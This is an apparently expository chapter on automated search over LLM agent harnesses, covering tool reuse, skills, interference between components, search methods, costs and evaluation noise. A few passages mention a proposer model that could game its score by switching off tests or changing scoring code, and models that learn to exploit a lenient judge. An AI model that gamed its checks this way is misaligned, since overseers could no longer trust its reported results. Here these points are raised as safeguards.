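An agent's model has to read its prompt on every call and balance each extra instruction against the others. A tool's code can be as long as necessary, because the model reads only a short description of how to call it. Running the code usually takes almost no compute. A programmer or a model can check the tool in isolation with unit tests, which run it on small inputs with known answers. Tools can also call other tools, so an agent that already has a reliable tool for reading a file format can write a search tool for those files without rewriting the code that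 reads them.

For these reasons, tools are the components most likely to build on one another. Prompts can accumulate advice, but later advice can't call earlier advice the way a new tool can call an existing one.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of tool reuse. GPT-4, then a strong and expensive model, used three examples of a type of problem to write a Python function for solving it, then used three more to write unit tests. The system packaged the function with the examples of its use from those tests and gave it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was much cheaper.

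GPT-4 wrote a tool for putting five objects in order from a list of clues. The tool tried every possible order and checked each against the clues, so GPT-3.5 only had to turn the clues into a function call. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.4% to 79.7%. On finding a meeting time that suits everyone, a tool raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 18.9% to 100%, while GPT-4 without a tool scored 55.6%.

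A call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5. Suppose it cost exactly 15 times as much, making the tool took ten GPT-4 calls, and answering each of 1,000 questions took one call. Making the tool with GPT-4 and answering the questions with GPT-3.5 would cost as much as 1,150 GPT-3.5 calls, whereas answering them all with GPT-4 would cost as much as 15,000.

The researchers also tried reusing text instead of code, giving GPT-3.5 step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had written for the ordering problem. GPT-3.5's accuracy was only 36.8%. A weaker model given written reasoning still has to carry out each step itself.

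All six types of problem are simple and have exact algorithms, but GPT-3.5 failed in all five attempts to make a valid tool for three of them, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. The unit tests served mainly as examples for the cheaper model. When a test failed, the tool-making model could correct the way the test called the function but not the function itself, and error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials.

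*Voyager* (2023) went further by letting tools build on earlier tools. Voyager is a GPT-4 agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into objects. When the agent writes a program that completes a task, it saves the program in a skill library, where later programs can call it. In an ablation without the library, the agent's progress tended to level off late in a run. The agent could also use its library for unfamiliar tasks in a new world.

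This is what we would expect if skills build on one another, but Minecraft is an unusually favourable test. Its advanced objects require simpler ones, so an old skill is often a step in a new one. It is also easy to check whether a program has produced the object. Few office or software tasks have both of these properties.

### Newer evidence on tools and skills

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, let a coding agent write its own tools while fixing a bug. They made two small changes to mini-swe-agent. The opening prompt now includes instructions for writing a tool as a script, and a message after every step prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help.

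Some of the tools improve on standard commands. A common command for editing text reports success even when it can't find the text to replace, so the agent may believe it has changed a file when it hasn't. One of the agent's own editing tools prints a warning when the text is not found. Another tool displays library catalogue records in readable form, which helped with a bug in software that processes them.

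On the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the agent outscored mini-swe-agent with all four models tested, by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per bug rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Luck could explain part of any one gain, but it is a less likely explanation for gains with all four models.

On a subset of 60 bugs, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, while three systems that had already rewritten their own code in long searches solved 50.0% to 56.7%. Live-SWE-agent solved only five more bugs than the best of them, and Xia and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier work.

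These results show that an agent can benefit from writing tools for the task at hand, but not that tools build on one another across tasks, because Live-SWE-agent starts each bug with only the command line. It has no archive and no outer loop that selects good tools.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills, a type of component that agents can keep. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference files. The benchmark has 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Skills curated by human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness, and every combination improved.

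On three of the combinations, the researchers also asked the agent to write its own skills before solving each task.

| Harness and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-curated skills | Change with model-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

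Li and colleagues traced the losses to three problems. The agent sometimes never found the skills it had written, writing them sometimes took effort away from the task, and some skills contained mistakes stated with confidence.

This result is a serious warning for any system that saves whatever a model writes. It is weaker evidence against an outer loop, because no search tested these skills or threw out the bad ones. A loop that scored each skill on several tasks could reject one that was wrong or that the agent never opened. It would also write each skill once instead of on every task. This experiment doesn't show whether enough good skills would remain.

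The benefit of the human skills is probably overstated too, because the researchers left out of the benchmark any tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Each task also comes with skills that suit it, whereas a working agent must choose from whatever its user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence on skills has this problem, and proposes a benchmark in which the agent chooses from a library.

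Even well-chosen skills can lower an agent's performance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that in an earlier edition of SkillsBench, human-curated skills lowered the score on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. The losses occurred on tasks the model could already do well, where the skill's advice conflicted with the model's own approach.

### When good changes combine badly

Two components that each improve an agent can make it worse when combined. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks. Adding an instruction to run the tests before finishing raises this to 55. Adding only a tool that shortens long command output, so that the agent doesn't lose track, raises it to 54. With both, the tool removes the names of the failing tests from the output, so the agent decides that its work is finished and solves only 47.

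If $S_0$ is the score of the original agent, $S_A$ and $S_B$ the scores with one change each, and $S_{AB}$ the score with both, the usual measure of interaction is

$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0.$$

In the example, $I = 47 - 55 - 54 + 50 = -12$. If the two gains had added up, the agent would have scored 59, which is 12 points more than it did. A negative interaction doesn't always mean that combining the changes is worse than using one alone. If the agent had scored 57 with both changes, $I$ would be −2, but using both would still be the best choice.

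*Beneath the Surface* (2026) measured interactions between the parts of harnesses that outer loops had evolved. Two harnesses from HyperAgents, a search method, had interactions of −6.3 and −6.6 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Two from Agentic Harness Engineering had estimates of 0.0 and +2.1, which are compatible with no interaction. Complete harnesses still did better than either of their parts alone in six of eight cases, so interference usually reduced the benefit of combining changes without eliminating it.

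*Agentic Harness Engineering* includes an ablation that put one evolved component at a time into the original harness. Memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) each raised the score, but the new system prompt lowered it. The separate gains added up to more than the gain from the complete harness. The memory helped on hard tasks but led to needless checking on easy ones.

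Extra components may be particularly harmful to weak models. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on HotpotQA. In ten repeated runs of the main combinations, tool use alone scored an average of 0.233 out of 1, compared with 0.177 for all five components together.

A component's effect also depends on the task. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a module that made the agent explore several alternatives raised its score on desktop tasks by 2.8 points but lowered its score on software bugs from 73.0 to 71.4.

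Prompts can interfere with one another in less predictable ways. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking text that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on competition mathematics. The search found that adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a prompt with a strict answer format cut the score from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

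A hill climb has some protection against bad combinations because it tests each new change on top of those it has already accepted. The risk is greater when a loop merges parts that developed separately. GEPA has an optional merge step that combines the modules changed by two candidates with a common ancestor. On GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4. But on Qwen3 8B, the IFBench score fell from 38.6 to 28.2, below the original prompts' score. Interference between the merged modules may not be the only cause, since the program GEPA returned had done well on the selection set and may have failed to transfer to the new kinds of instruction.

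Combining the components that score best individually doesn't reliably produce the best agent. *Learning from Research* (2026) combined five evolved modules on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Replacing a skills module that scored 75.4% on its own with one that scored 73.7% raised the combined score from 80.7% to 84.8%. There were only 57 tasks with three runs each, so the 1.7-point gap between the two modules' individual scores is about three runs and could easily be chance.

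Changing one component can also make another obsolete. *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer*, by the AI company Imbue, describes a prompt that stopped working after a change to an agent's tools. Imbue built an optimiser that can change prompts and the surrounding code together.

The tool that shortens output would pass all of its own unit tests, because it does what its author intended. The damage shows up only when the whole agent runs, and a loop can't run every combination of components. The number of combinations doubles with each optional component, so five give 32 and 20 give more than a million.

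Some good combinations are also hard to find by changing one part at a time. In one case from *Beneath the Surface*, the original harness scored 69.9. With only one of two evolved parts, it scored 69.1 or 68.0, and with both it scored 72.6. A loop that tested the parts one by one and kept only improvements would have discarded both.

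## Searching over whole agent harnesses

A search can avoid that trap if the proposer is allowed to rewrite the agent's entire program. One candidate can then add a tool, explain it in the prompt and change the stopping rule, and the loop tests the three changes together.

The extra freedom makes the search harder in other ways. A general-purpose language such as Python can express any agent design, so there is no list of options to work through. Each test also costs far more than a test of a packing rule, because the agent has to attempt a set of tasks, with many model calls in each. Esakkiraja and colleagues estimate that the original agent cost $3.26 per task on one of the ServiceNow benchmarks. At that rate, one pass over the benchmark's 40 tasks would cost about $130, and testing 60 candidates would cost nearly $8,000. And if a candidate changes four parts at once and its score falls,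 it's impossible to tell from the score alone which change caused the drop.

### ADAS and the agent that programs agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced one of the first searches over complete agents. Its algorithm, Meta Agent Search, provides a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine work such as calling a language model. The proposer writes a single function that takes a task and returns an answer, and this function can make any number of model calls in any order.

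The archive starts with a few hand-designed agents, such as one that reasons step by step before answering and one that criticises and revises its own answer. On each turn, the proposer reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent in words, writes the code, and reviews its draft twice to make sure the idea is new. The loop then scores the agent on a validation set. If the code produces errors, the proposer has up to five attempts to repair it. The agent and its score then go into the archive.

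Hu and colleagues tried this on small puzzles from the ARC benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4 proposed the agents, which used the cheaper GPT-3.5. The search ran for 25 turns, using 20 puzzles to score candidates and 60 to test them.

On the third turn, the proposer wrote an agent that produced several answers, refined them and combined the best, and later agents tended to reuse this pattern. The best agent added an elaborate feedback system whose parts had first appeared on turns 5, 11 and 12. The agents that introduced those parts had not scored especially well, so hill climbing would probably have discarded them.

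On other benchmarks, the evolved agents beat the hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension (DROP) and 14.4 points on mathematics problems in several languages (MGSM). Agents evolved on mathematics led by 25.9 and 13.2 points when transferred to two other sets of mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so we can infer little from the size of these gains about how much the method would improve a recent model. Some of the gain may also come from test-time scaling, since agents that produce, refine and combine several answers use more computation per question.

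### Whether past designs help the proposer

The way ingredients accumulated in the ARC search suggests that the proposer was learning from its archive, but it might have written equally good agents without access to its earlier work. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this by repeating the ADAS procedure and changing only the proposer's input.

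The proposer's "cumulative" context contained every earlier agent, as in ADAS. The "parallel" context contained only the seven hand-designed agents from the start, so new agents didn't build on one another. The "evolutionary" context contained the seven best agents so far. GPT-4o was the proposer, GPT-3.5 worked inside the agents, and each search lasted 30 turns. The scores below are for held-out questions, averaged over three searches.

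| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the proposer all of its earlier agents gave worse results on all four benchmarks than showing it none of them. It also cost more, because the prompt grew on every turn.

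El and colleagues conclude that showing the proposer only the best designs improves the search. It does better than the cumulative method, but its advantage over parallel sampling appears mainly on the questions used for the search. On the held-out questions, parallel sampling has a slightly higher average, and three searches are too few to tell which is better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that this proposer benefited from its past designs.

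Thirty agents could still be more useful than one if they had different strengths, since a system could send each question to the agent most likely to answer it. El and colleagues measured this by comparing the questions that each pair of agents answered correctly. For right-or-wrong questions, if agents $i$ and $j$ answer $n_i$ and $n_j$ questions correctly, and $n_{ij}$ of these are the same questions, their similarity is

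$$\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}.$$

Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 36 questions, for a similarity of 0.6. If both are right on 54, the similarity is 0.9.

The evolved agents often succeeded on the same questions. The evolutionary method, which builds on the best agents, generally produced more similar agents than parallel sampling did. Measuring similarity by shared successes tends to rate accurate agents as similar, but a second measure that counts disagreements showed the same trends.

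With parallel sampling, 95.9% of the search questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 90 agents from the three searches. This is weak evidence that the agents have a wide range of abilities, because two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and 90 random guesses would almost always include the right option.

### AFlow's tree of workflows

AFlow, a 2025 system, searches a narrower space than ADAS. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an AFlow workflow as a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is one call to a language model, with its own prompt, temperature and output format, and the edges set the order of the calls. A simple workflow might have three nodes that each answer the same question and a fourth that picks the most common answer.

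AFlow finds new workflows by tree search, in which each new workflow is an edited copy of an earlier one. If there are $n$ candidates and candidate $i$ has score $s_i$, AFlow chooses it as the parent with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\frac{e^{\alpha s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}}.$$

The first term gives every candidate the same small chance, and the second adds more for higher scores. If three workflows score 60, 65 and 70, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, AFlow picks them about 8%, 16% and 76% of the time. It can therefore still go back to a weak workflow if the leader stops improving.

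AgentSwift criticizes AFlow and ADAS for making it hard to add parts such as memory and planning, and for running a full benchmark test even on poor candidates. It trains a small language model to predict an agent's score from its design and a description of the task, so the search can skip unpromising candidates. On seven benchmarks, its agents beat those from earlier methods by an average of 8.34%. But building and checking the predictor required scores for 220 agents, so this extra work is worthwhile only if several searches can use the same predictor.

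*Learning from Research* points out that ADAS and AFlow were tested mainly on fixed questions and coding problems. The main 2026 methods work on agents that may take dozens of actions in a changing environment. The cause of a failure at the end of such a run can lie many steps earlier, and a score or short summary may omit it.

### Giving the proposer the raw records

Lee and colleagues built Meta-Harness to fix this lack of information. They estimate that one evaluation produced about 8,000 tokens of material for the proposer in GEPA's largest experiment, about 22,000 in AlphaEvolve's, and up to 10 million in their own.

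That is too much to fit in a prompt, so Meta-Harness stores each candidate's code, scores and traces in its own folder. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6. It searches the folders with ordinary commands and opens the files it needs. In one search, it read a median of 82 files per turn, about 40% of them code and 40% traces.

In the text-classification ablation described earlier, only the raw traces helped much. Adding summaries to the code and scores left the median candidate at 34.9%, hardly better than without them. The lack of traces may also explain why the proposer tested by El and colleagues gained nothing from its history. It received only code and scores, and in the cumulative setting it had to take in every earlier agent at once. The two studies used very different models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

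The log of a search on TerminalBench-2 shows how a proposer can use the records to find a harmful edit. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each combined a sensible bug fix with new cleanup instructions, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer noticed that both candidates included these instructions, which had led the agent to delete files the task still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept two of the fixes, and scored 63.3%. A later candidate with softer cleanup instructions also did badly. The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on a few noisy scores.

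After six candidates in a row scored below the starting harness, the proposer stopped changing how the agent worked and instead gave it more information. The new harness, which was the best candidate of the search, lists the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine before the model's first turn. This takes about 80 lines of code and saves the two to four turns the agent usually needs to find these things out.

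Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness in three areas:

- **Text classification.** With GPT-OSS-120B as the base model and 40 candidates, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on test questions. ACE, a hand-designed method that keeps notes on past examples, scored 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. The lead came mostly from one legal dataset, where the scores were 45% and 29%. On a chemistry dataset, ACE was slightly ahead.
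- **Mathematics.** The search produced 109 candidates for a harness that looks up similar solved problems, and selected one using GPT-OSS-20B. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, this harness scored an average of 4.7 points more than no lookup, across that model and four others. It beat an ordinary keyword search by only 1.3 points.
- **Command-line tasks.** On TerminalBench-2, the evolved harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness that it extends. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%.

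The lead with Opus amounts to one or two of the 89 tasks, and the search had already used those tasks, so the lead could easily be luck. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a later analysis of Meta-Harness, keeps the tasks for choosing a harness separate from those for testing it.

Lee and colleagues also compared search methods on text classification, giving each the same proposer and the same number of evaluations. Meta-Harness's best candidate scored 56.7% on the search questions. The best of a set of independent attempts scored 44.2%, OpenEvolve 43.3% and GEPA 40.2%. The comparison limited evaluations but not the tokens that the proposer could read, and Meta-Harness's proposer reads many more than the other methods' do.

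The quality of the proposer and its instructions probably matters a lot. Lee and colleagues found that rewriting the proposer's instructions by hand improved the search more than adding turns or candidates did, and they recommend running several short trial searches to refine them. They tested only one proposer, but *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) measures how well different agents can build other agents. The less successful agents often settled early on a minimal design and stopped developing it, while the successful ones spent longer reasoning between tests and requested fewer scores.

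### Attaching a prediction to each edit

In Meta-Harness, the proposer decides how to work out which edit helped. *Agentic Harness Engineering* makes that step part of the loop. Its starting agent has only a shell tool, so any improvement must come from something the search added. The harness keeps seven kinds of component, including prompts, tools, middleware and long-term memory, in separate files. The loop records each edit separately and can undo one without changing the others.

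In each round, the agent attempts every task at least twice. A second agent, the debugger, reads the traces and writes a report on each task explaining why it succeeded or failed, along with an overview of the whole benchmark. The proposer starts with the overview and can open the reports or the original traces when it needs more detail. For every edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. After the next run, the loop compares these predictions with the results and undoes edits that did not work.

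Suppose the proposer adds a tool that should fix tasks 3 and 7, and a memory note that should fix task 12. On the next run, tasks 3 and 7 pass but task 12 still fails. The loop can keep the tool and remove the note, even though it tested both in the same run.

This depends on how accurate the predictions are. The proposer predicted fixes fairly well but missed most of the tasks that got worse. On average, 33.7% of the predicted fixes happened, and the proposer had predicted 51.4% of the fixes that occurred, compared with 6.5% and 10.6% for random predictions. For tasks that got worse, the corresponding figures were only 11.8% and 11.1%, about twice the rate for random predictions. Results also vary by chance, because an agent that solves a task half the time may fail it on one turn and solve it on the next without any useful edit.

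The loop also prevents the proposer from changing the scoring code or the model settings, so the proposer can't raise the score by switching off a test or making the model reason for longer.

The main experiment used GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting for the agent, the debugger and the proposer. Ten turns on Terminal-Bench 2 took about 32 hours and at least 1,780 task attempts. The best harness from the ten turns scored 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding harness, although Codex was slightly ahead on the 30 hardest tasks. The experiment ran only one search, and it chose the best harness using the same 89 tasks that had guided the search. Some of the 7.3-point gain over the starting agent is therefore probably selection error.

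*Learning from Research* takes a slower approach to the same problem. Its search, ScholarEvolve, changes one module at a time while holding the others fixed, so a change in score can have only one deliberate cause. Each change to a module needs a separate evaluation. The search adds up the separate gains to pick promising combinations, then tests them as complete harnesses. A new harness replaces the old one only if a confidence interval for its gain lies entirely above zero. On the harder part of AppWorld, this method raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 49.6% to 63.6%.

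### Testing a patch on one failing task

StarHarness, the ServiceNow loop, is meant to reduce wasted evaluations and overfitting. To reduce wasted evaluations, it runs the selection set only after a patch fixes one failing task, as described earlier.

The one-task test can greatly reduce the number of attempts the loop needs. Suppose the proposer writes 40 patches and the selection set has 20 tasks. Testing every patch in full would take 800 task attempts. If only 12 patches pass the first test, the loop needs 40 attempts for that test and 240 to test those 12 in full, or 280 in all. However, the loop rejects any patch that would help a little on many tasks but can't get the agent to solve the chosen one. The first test can also let useless patches through. If the agent already solves the chosen task in 30% of attempts, a patch that does nothing will pass 30% of the time.

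To guard against overfitting, Esakkiraja and colleagues run the original agent on the tasks and sort them by score and type of failure. They then divide the tasks so that the search and selection sets contain a similar mix. They also forbid the proposer from writing code that recognises particular tasks.

The agent used GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning, and the proposer also used GPT-5.4. The search started from the default settings of Stirrup, an open agent framework.

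| Benchmark | Tasks | Original score | Evolved score | Accepted patches | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench (finding causes of system failures) | 40 | 40.0% | 75.0% | 4 | 31.7 points |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (service tickets) | 103 | 23.3% | 43.7% | 12 | 15.1 points |
| AutomationBench (finance workflows) | 100 | 57.1% | 83.2% | 5 | 29.3 points |

The last column is a better measure of the improvement because the full scores include tasks used for the search. On ITBench and EnterpriseOps-Gym, the gains were 45.0 and 22.0 points on the tasks used for the search, and smaller on the held-out tasks. Some overfitting may have occurred, but most of the improvement remained.

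Gains of this size partly reflect a poor match between the default harness and the software it used. Many patches on EnterpriseOps-Gym fixed how the agent called a strict server. Codex already cleans up such calls, and it scored 41.7% there without any search, only two points below the evolved harness. Automatic search can still save an engineer the work of finding these fixes, but there may be far fewer to find in a good hand-built harness.

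*HarnessX* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its loop raised scores by an average of 14.5 points across 15 model-benchmark pairs, with the largest gains where starting scores were lowest. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. On GAIA, a varied set of general-assistant tasks, evolving a single harness stopped producing gains, but keeping several variants and choosing among them for each task raised the score by 13.6 points. So variety can help when a loop deliberately preserves it, even though the agents El and colleagues studied had little of it.

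### When a search pays for itself

A search has to earn back its cost over the tasks that the finished agent performs. If the search costs $C$, the original agent costs $c_0$ per task and the evolved agent costs $c_1$, the number of tasks needed to break even is

$$n^{*} = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_1}.$$

A search that cost $2,000 and saved 50 cents per task would pay for itself after 4,000 tasks.

Esakkiraja and colleagues report the agents' cost per task before and after evolution, but not the cost of the searches. Suppose each search, including the proposer's calls, cost as much as 1,000 attempts by the original agent.

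| Benchmark | Cost per task before | Cost per task after | Assumed search cost | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | $3.26 | $2.70 | $3,260 | about 5,800 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | $1.23 | $0.58 | $1,230 | about 1,900 |
| AutomationBench | $0.14 | $0.10 | $140 | 3,500 |

The search on AutomationBench would be by far the cheapest, but it would take longer to recoup its cost than the one on EnterpriseOps-Gym. The cost of a search here is proportional to the cost of a task, so the break-even point depends on the percentage saved on each task, not on the task's price.

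This sum works only if the evolved agent is cheaper to run. The agents in the ADAS-style searches by El and colleagues generally cost more per question than the hand-designed ones, so any benefit had to come from accuracy. The researchers therefore compared the cost of each correct answer. If the original and evolved agents succeed on fractions $a_0$ and $a_1$ of tasks, the search breaks even when

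$$\frac{C + n c_1}{n a_1} = \frac{c_0}{a_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n^{*} = \frac{C}{a_1 c_0/a_0 - c_1}.$$

When the evolved agent's running cost rises by at least as large a proportion as its accuracy, the denominator of the last fraction is zero or negative, and the search never pays for itself, however many tasks the agent performs.

El and colleagues found that searches using parallel sampling broke even after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. The searches never broke even on the other two benchmarks or with the other ways of choosing context. On MGSM, for example, accuracy rose by 13 points, but the evolved agents were too expensive to run.

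The same formula gives much more favorable results for the ServiceNow harnesses, because they both raised accuracy and lowered cost. Assuming the same search cost, counting the higher success rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym cuts the break-even point from about 1,900 tasks to about 710. The evolved agent needed about 10 turns per task instead of 18, whereas the ADAS agents often gained accuracy by making more model calls.

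Cost per correct answer is a fair measure when wrong answers are easy to recognise and discard. If a wrong answer does damage, such as sending a payment to the wrong supplier, accuracy is worth more and the search recovers its cost sooner.

The evolved harness also has to stay useful until it reaches the break-even point. A company that handles 100 tickets a week would need more than four months to reach 1,900. If it changed its base model or its software before then, it might have to pay for another search, unless the old harness still worked.

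## How candidates are scored, and how scores mislead

A search is worthwhile only if the harness it picks really is better than the original, and the loop's only evidence for that is a score. The score also determines which candidates become parents, so an error in it can misdirect the rest of the search.

### Four kinds of evaluator

*EvoX* (2026) defines an evaluator as a function that returns a score and artifacts, such as logs or error messages, for each candidate. Some evaluators produce much more reliable scores than others.

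The most reliable evaluators check an answer exactly and give the same result every time. For example, an exact check can confirm that AlphaEvolve's algorithm multiplies two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 scalar multiplications. Such a checker fails only if its code has a mistake or leaves out a requirement.

Timed runs are slightly less reliable, because a program's speed varies with the machine and what else is running on it. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* (2025) measures how long a program takes to train a model to a set level of error. The best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record, a gap small enough to need repeated runs to confirm it. A program could also save time by doing less work, so the evaluator supplies its own data and error calculation and overrides any changes the program makes to them.

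Most agent searches rely on a finite set of test tasks, where chance affects the score even if the grading is perfect.

Model judges are the least reliable scorers, but some work, such as reviewing a contract, has no complete mechanical test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt searches with model judges in production. The judges gave too much credit for tidy code with good names and comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. Optimising against a judge can make these errors worse. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment that trained models on GSM8K using a judge without access to the answers. The judge passed more and more solutions, while accuracy stayed flat.

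### The luckiest of fifty

Imagine 50 candidates that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 40%. The evaluator scores each one on 90 independent trials. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{90}} \approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 percentage points. Most candidates will score between 35% and 45%, but the loop keeps the highest scorer. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about

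$$0.40 + 2.25 \times 0.052 \approx 0.52.$$

The search seems to have gained 12 points, though nothing has improved. This is the selection error described earlier, often called the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding multiples as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The table shows the winner's average score when every candidate's true accuracy is 40%.

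| Candidates | Winner's score with 90 trials each | Winner's score with 900 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 45% | 42% |
| 16 | 49% | 43% |
| 50 | 52% | 44% |

Many searches have fewer than 90 separate questions. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 a year, so a search may run each question three times. Scores from repeated trials on a fixed set of questions vary less than scores from independent trials, because every repeat contains the same mix of easy and hard questions.

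Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. If $p_x$ is the chance that an agent solves question $x$, the variance of a single trial is

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x[p_x]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)]}_{\text{prediction noise}}.$$

Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise from the model's different answers to the same question.

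Suppose our agent solves half of the questions 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its accuracy is still 40%, with a data variance of 0.09 and a prediction variance of 0.15. If we run it three times on a fixed set of 30 questions, 15 of each kind, only prediction noise affects the score. The standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.15/90}$, or 4.1 points, and the best of 50 equally good candidates scores about 49% instead of 52%.

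However, those 90 runs are a worse guide to new questions than 90 separate questions would be. The standard error for that purpose is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{30} + \frac{0.15}{90}} \approx 0.068,$$

or 6.8 points, and more repeats shrink only the second term.

Comparing candidates question by question removes much of the data noise, since a hard set of questions lowers all their scores. Wang finds that most of the remaining noise is usually prediction noise, so averaging several runs helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs can typically detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 11 points. With paired comparison and averaging, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

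### How much loops overstate their gains

The example assumes that all candidates are equal, but real candidates differ. Hu and Tang measured the effect in working loops, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. On each turn, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on the selection set. They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions.

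In runs whose hypotheses were fixed in advance, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on the question-sorting task, but not on GSM8K.

The problem was worst when there was little left to improve. When loops with 16 questions started from an instruction that was already good, they showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

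GEPA's selection scores were also too high. With 16 selection questions, its selection score on a task of sorting bank customers' queries rose by 18.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 1.2 points. GEPA's published gains don't have this problem, because they come from separate test sets.

A lucky score can also hold up the search, because later candidates have to beat it. In one search by Tian and colleagues, the loop accepted a harness with such a lucky score that it rejected the next eight candidates. The researchers now measure every accepted harness again before judging the next candidate. In another of their searches, three harnesses scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when accepted, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. They also require evidence that an edit's code ran during the test, since an edit that never runs can only win by luck.

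Hu and Tang tried several rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a change, including one that chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None did better over whole runs than keeping the highest scorer. Strict rules avoid some bad changes but also reject good ones.

A small audit at the end was a better way to measure the gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had not used for selection. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search and removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. They tested only prompts, on tasks with short answers. An agent's runs vary more, so the winner's curse is probably larger in harness search.

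### Agent design on AIME

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how noise can affect a search for agents. It compares ADAS and ShinkaEvolve with random sampling, in which a model writes each agent from the same prompt without seeing earlier ones. The agents used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and could call it up to ten times per question. ADAS could run up to 90 evaluations, ShinkaEvolve ran about 60, and random sampling ran 50.

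Each search chose its best agent by running every candidate three times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The researchers then tested the chosen agents on AIME 2025 and compared them with a majority vote over five or ten answers to each question.

Accuracy dropped by more than 10% between the two exams for all three searches, but by only about 5% for majority voting. The 2025 exam was probably harder, but that should have affected every method. On the 2025 questions, majority voting beat every agent that the searches had chosen.

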